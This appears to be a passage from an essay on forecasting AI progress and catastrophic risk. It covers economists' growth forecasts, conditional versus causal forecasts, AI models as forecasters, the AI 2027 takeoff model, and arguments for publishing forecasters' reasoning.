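The third option works only if the evidence arrives. A planner who gives each camp an even chance of being right should pay up to $1.9 trillion to learn today which camp is right, because the answer has a 50% chance of preventing a needless delay that would lose $3.9 trillion.

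Real evidence is weaker. The best crux from the 2023 debate was whether testers would find certain dangerous abilities in AI by the end of 2030. The concerned camp gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics gave it 1%. If it happened, the concerned camp would put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the sceptics would put it at 1%. Neither camp would change its decision, because the sceptics would still be below the 4% threshold and the concerned camp would be above it with or without the finding.

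A planner who is unsure which camp to believe would learn more, because the finding is 25 times as likely if the concerned camp is right. Take the planner who gives that camp a 10% chance:

chance of the finding: 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.4%

chance that the concerned camp is right, given the finding: 2.5 / 3.4 = 74%

risk given the finding: 0.74 × 25% + 0.26 × 1% ≈ 19%

The planner would then delay. If waiting cost nothing, the test would be worth 3.4% of the roughly $15 trillion net gain, or $0.5 trillion. If waiting halved the delay's benefit, the test would be worth about $0.2 trillion. A planner who started with even chances would favour the delay whatever the testers found, so the test would be worth nothing for this decision. The calculation is rough because it mixes medians from different questions, but it suggests a gap in the 2023 scores, which measured how far an answer would move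 people's forecasts but not whether it would change what anyone should do.

### From capabilities to consequences

Planners also need to know what effects AI would have once it had certain abilities, and forecasters who agree about the abilities can still disagree about the effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much each kind of disagreement matters. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They used the same slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 that the institute's expert panel had seen.

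The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was for the US economy to grow by 3.3% a year in 2025–29 and 3.5% in 2045–49, compared with 2.5% in both periods in their overall forecasts. They most often attributed this limited growth to the slow spread of new technology, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

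The researchers then split the variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29. They had asked each person for a low, middle and high forecast, both overall and for the rapid scenario, along with the scenario's probability. From these they worked out what each person must expect if progress isn't rapid. If someone expects growth of 2.5% overall and 3.3% in a rapid scenario with a 14% chance, then:

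growth if progress isn't rapid = (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.3) / 0.86 ≈ 2.4%

The result has four parts:

| Share of total variance | Each person's own uncertainty | Disagreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| The pace of AI progress | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Economists disagreed about fifty times as much about the effects of AI as about its pace. In the raw answers, the middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario a chance between 6.7% and 20%. Since that scenario adds only about one percentage point to expected growth, using 20% instead of 6.7% changes a growth forecast by about 0.13 points. But the middle half of forecasts for growth in the rapid scenario ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

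This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 claim that people disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". The contrast may be weaker than it looks, because two people who both assume "rapid" progress could picture different abilities, and some of their disagreement about AI would then count as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because the written reasons suggest that most people who departed from the description did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

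Merging the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%, and none of that variation counts as disagreement about pace in the split. A finer split probably wouldn't reverse the result, though, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points. A more serious limit is that the 16.1% and 0.3% describe economists, so they can't show why economists disagree with the heads of AI companies, who may expect AI to advance well beyond the rapid scenario.

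Political developments are also hard to infer from AI capabilities. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, AI agents and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He was mostly wrong about a surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. In *AI 2027*, China brings its AI labs together by mid-2026, but in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. These forecasts come from one person and his team, but they suggest that a good record on capabilities doesn't imply a good record on politics.

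Even agreement about a policy's effects may not settle whether to adopt it. Economists expected a government job guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey, but only 13.7% supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

Economists forecast that 55.0% of American adults would be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, and 59.2% if it was slow. The difference is about 11 million people. Karger and colleagues warn that the difference isn't an estimate of AI's effect alone, because worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways too.

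A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, while a causal forecast gives the difference that the other event would make. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) uses an American election to show how the two can differ. Forecasters might expect a worse economy in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026, but a bad economy under a Republican president could be the reason the Democrats win.

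The planner's delay has the same problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI incident, which would make a delay much more likely:

| | Serious incident (20%) | No incident (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments delay AI | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a delay | 27% | 4.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a delay | 30% | 5% |

The delay cuts the risk by a tenth in both columns. But the overall risk is 19.5% if governments delay AI and 6.3% if they don't, because most delays follow an incident. A planner who asked forecasters only those two conditional questions would conclude that delaying AI triples the risk.

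Asking about each column separately solves the problem here. Alexander reports that people at the Forecasting Research Institute see this as a general approach, in which a causal forecast combines many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for AI forecasters. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method depends on someone thinking of the right factors. A list that left out the AI incident would give the wrong answer, however many other factors it included.

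Causal forecasts are hard to test because nobody can rerun history without the policy, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and play on from there many times to see what difference the change makes. The real world is much harder to forecast than a game, but the experiment could show how much worse AI forecasters do on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

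AI models may still struggle with ordinary conditional questions. About a year earlier, the institute had found that they did significantly worse on these than on standard forecasts. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the models had improved but still trailed the best superforecasters on such questions.

### Forecasts by AI models

On ordinary questions, AI forecasters have caught up with the best people. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he changed his mind a year later. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in late August 2026. He works with a company that builds such agents, but the leaderboard is public.

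In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risks in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Every week, each model searches the web and updates its probabilities, giving a short rationale and its main sources. The dashboard reports the median of four models, which at launch were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

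The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the first results with the expert panel's answers to a similar question that spring. Both concern the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity:

| Deadline | AI models | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' forecasts for 2050 also differed, ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Because the four models come from two companies and were trained on much of the same text, they probably make many of the same mistakes, so their median is less reliable than that of four independent forecasters.

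In AIRO's conditional questions about AI progress, each model first forecasts the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, then forecasts the risks assuming the score turns out higher or lower than expected. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the group's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would take the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The increase isn't the effect of capabilities alone, because a high score might also be a sign of heavy investment or a race between companies.

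The institute's main reason for trusting the forecasts is that an AI model matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench benchmark in July 2026. That is good evidence of skill on questions that can be settled soon, but not on questions about catastrophes by 2100. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and AI solved one in September.

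Jason Abaluck, an economist at Yale and a co-author of the survey on AI's economic effects, proposes using forecasts by AI systems to decide when to regulate AI companies. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), he suggests that an outside body run several of these systems with read-only access to the companies' code, training runs and research notes. They would forecast the chance of events such as a biological disaster if a company released its next model, and a high enough forecast would trigger regulation. These forecasters would have private information that outside crowds lack. But the most important forecasts would be the hardest to check, because if regulators blocked the release, nobody would find out whether the forecast had been right.

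### Models with visible assumptions

Someone who disagrees with a forecast can change one of its assumptions and see how the forecast changes if it comes from an explicit model, but not if it comes from a crowd. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) built such a model for *AI 2027* in *Takeoff Forecast*. It starts with an AI system that can do the job of the best human coder, but much faster and more cheaply. They assumed that this system would exist in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training would not grow, and estimated the time from then to superintelligence.

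For each step they estimated how long human researchers would take without help from AI, and then how much faster AI would make the work:

| Milestone | Median date (80% range) | Speed-up from AI | Human-only time to next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 times | 19 years |
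| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 times | |

In the second step, for example, 19 years of research would take about nine months at 25 times human speed and about four weeks at 250 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the speed-up grows gradually between the two milestones, and their median for the step is about four months.

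The three human-only times add up to 118 years, which the model compresses into 13 months. A reader who thinks slow experiments would limit the speed-up to five times throughout would instead get nearly 24 years (118 ÷ 5). Adding medians gives only a rough estimate, but it lets the reader see what they and the forecasters disagree about, which isn't possible with the Metaculus median of 28 months.

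It also illustrates the main objection to the model, that its assumptions determine its conclusion. Someone who believes that AI will make research hundreds of times faster will get a fast takeoff from the model, and someone who doubts it has no reason to accept the model's speed-ups. Kokotajlo and Lifland took some of these figures from surveys of AI researchers, but nobody has seen research run at 250 times human speed, so they can't check the figures against experience. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

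The objection is weaker against the full forecast than against its median. The 80% range for superintelligence extends past 2100, so a fast takeoff isn't certain under the model. But a reader who remembers only "about a year" misses that uncertainty, just as a reader who sees only a crowd's median misses the spread of its forecasts.

Explicit models are also easy to revise when evidence arrives. Kokotajlo and Lifland released a new model at the end of 2025, and about three months later AI Futures, the group behind it, reported that it now expected advanced AI sooner. Readers can compare the two versions to see which assumptions changed. According to Nardo, the group's models don't try to predict how governments will respond, and treat this as an outside input. That omission matters to government planners.

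### Reasons or numbers

The 2024 post *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting* argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than their final numbers. It was written by a co-founder of FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasting systems. The post recommends that forecasters publish the facts they rely on with links to the original sources, the reasoning that connects those facts to the forecast, and a model whose numbers readers can change.

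On this view, forecasting tournaments discourage close study of a single question. Most have at least 30 questions, which the organisers need to identify the best forecasters, so competitors do better by avoiding large mistakes on all of them. The post's writer spent half a day on one question about a US Supreme Court case and was still improving the forecast at the end.

The case for publishing forecasters' reasons is strongest where their forecasts are least accurate. Few people need to know the reasons behind a rain forecast, because forecasters have been right often enough, but AI forecasters can't yet rely on their record in the same way. When the post appeared, Metaculus's average Brier score was 0.182 on AI questions and 0.11 on all questions (lower is better).

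The post also criticises the 2023 debate, whose 150-page report mentions almost none of the well-known models of AI risk and takeoff. Its writer expects that the two camps would have agreed more if they had worked with such models. Nobody has tested this, and the 2022 tournament gives a reason to doubt it. Epoch AI's model, run on the superforecasters' own inputs, produced a far higher chance of transformative AI than their direct forecasts did, and many of them doubted the model's central assumption. A shared model would have shown the camps where they disagreed, but it might not have brought them closer to agreement.

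Another proposal is for forecasters who disagree to write the final summary together, instead of leaving it to the researchers. The post cites a 2019 contest run by Scott Alexander in which pairs of opponents did this. By its count, four of the eight pairs reached a shared conclusion, including one on whether eating less slows ageing. There is much more evidence on the pairs' questions than on the risk of extinction, so fewer pairs would probably reach agreement about AI.

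The case for publishing aggregates anyway is that decisions already rest on forecasts, even if nobody writes them down. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger points out that debates about AI policy assume the risks are large enough to matter, but participants rarely state the probability they start from. Published estimates give them a common starting point, even if both experts and superforecasters are wrong. Someone can then say they are much less worried than the people in the study and explain why. Numbers are also quick to compare, and a group that commits to them in advance can't later claim to have expected whatever happened.

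Karger wants to track beliefs about existential risks the way a long-running survey tracks economists' expectations about inflation, growth and unemployment. Economists can compare their inflation forecasts with the actual figures within a year or so. For a catastrophe by 2100, a repeated survey could show whether the camps' estimates are getting closer, but not which camp was right.
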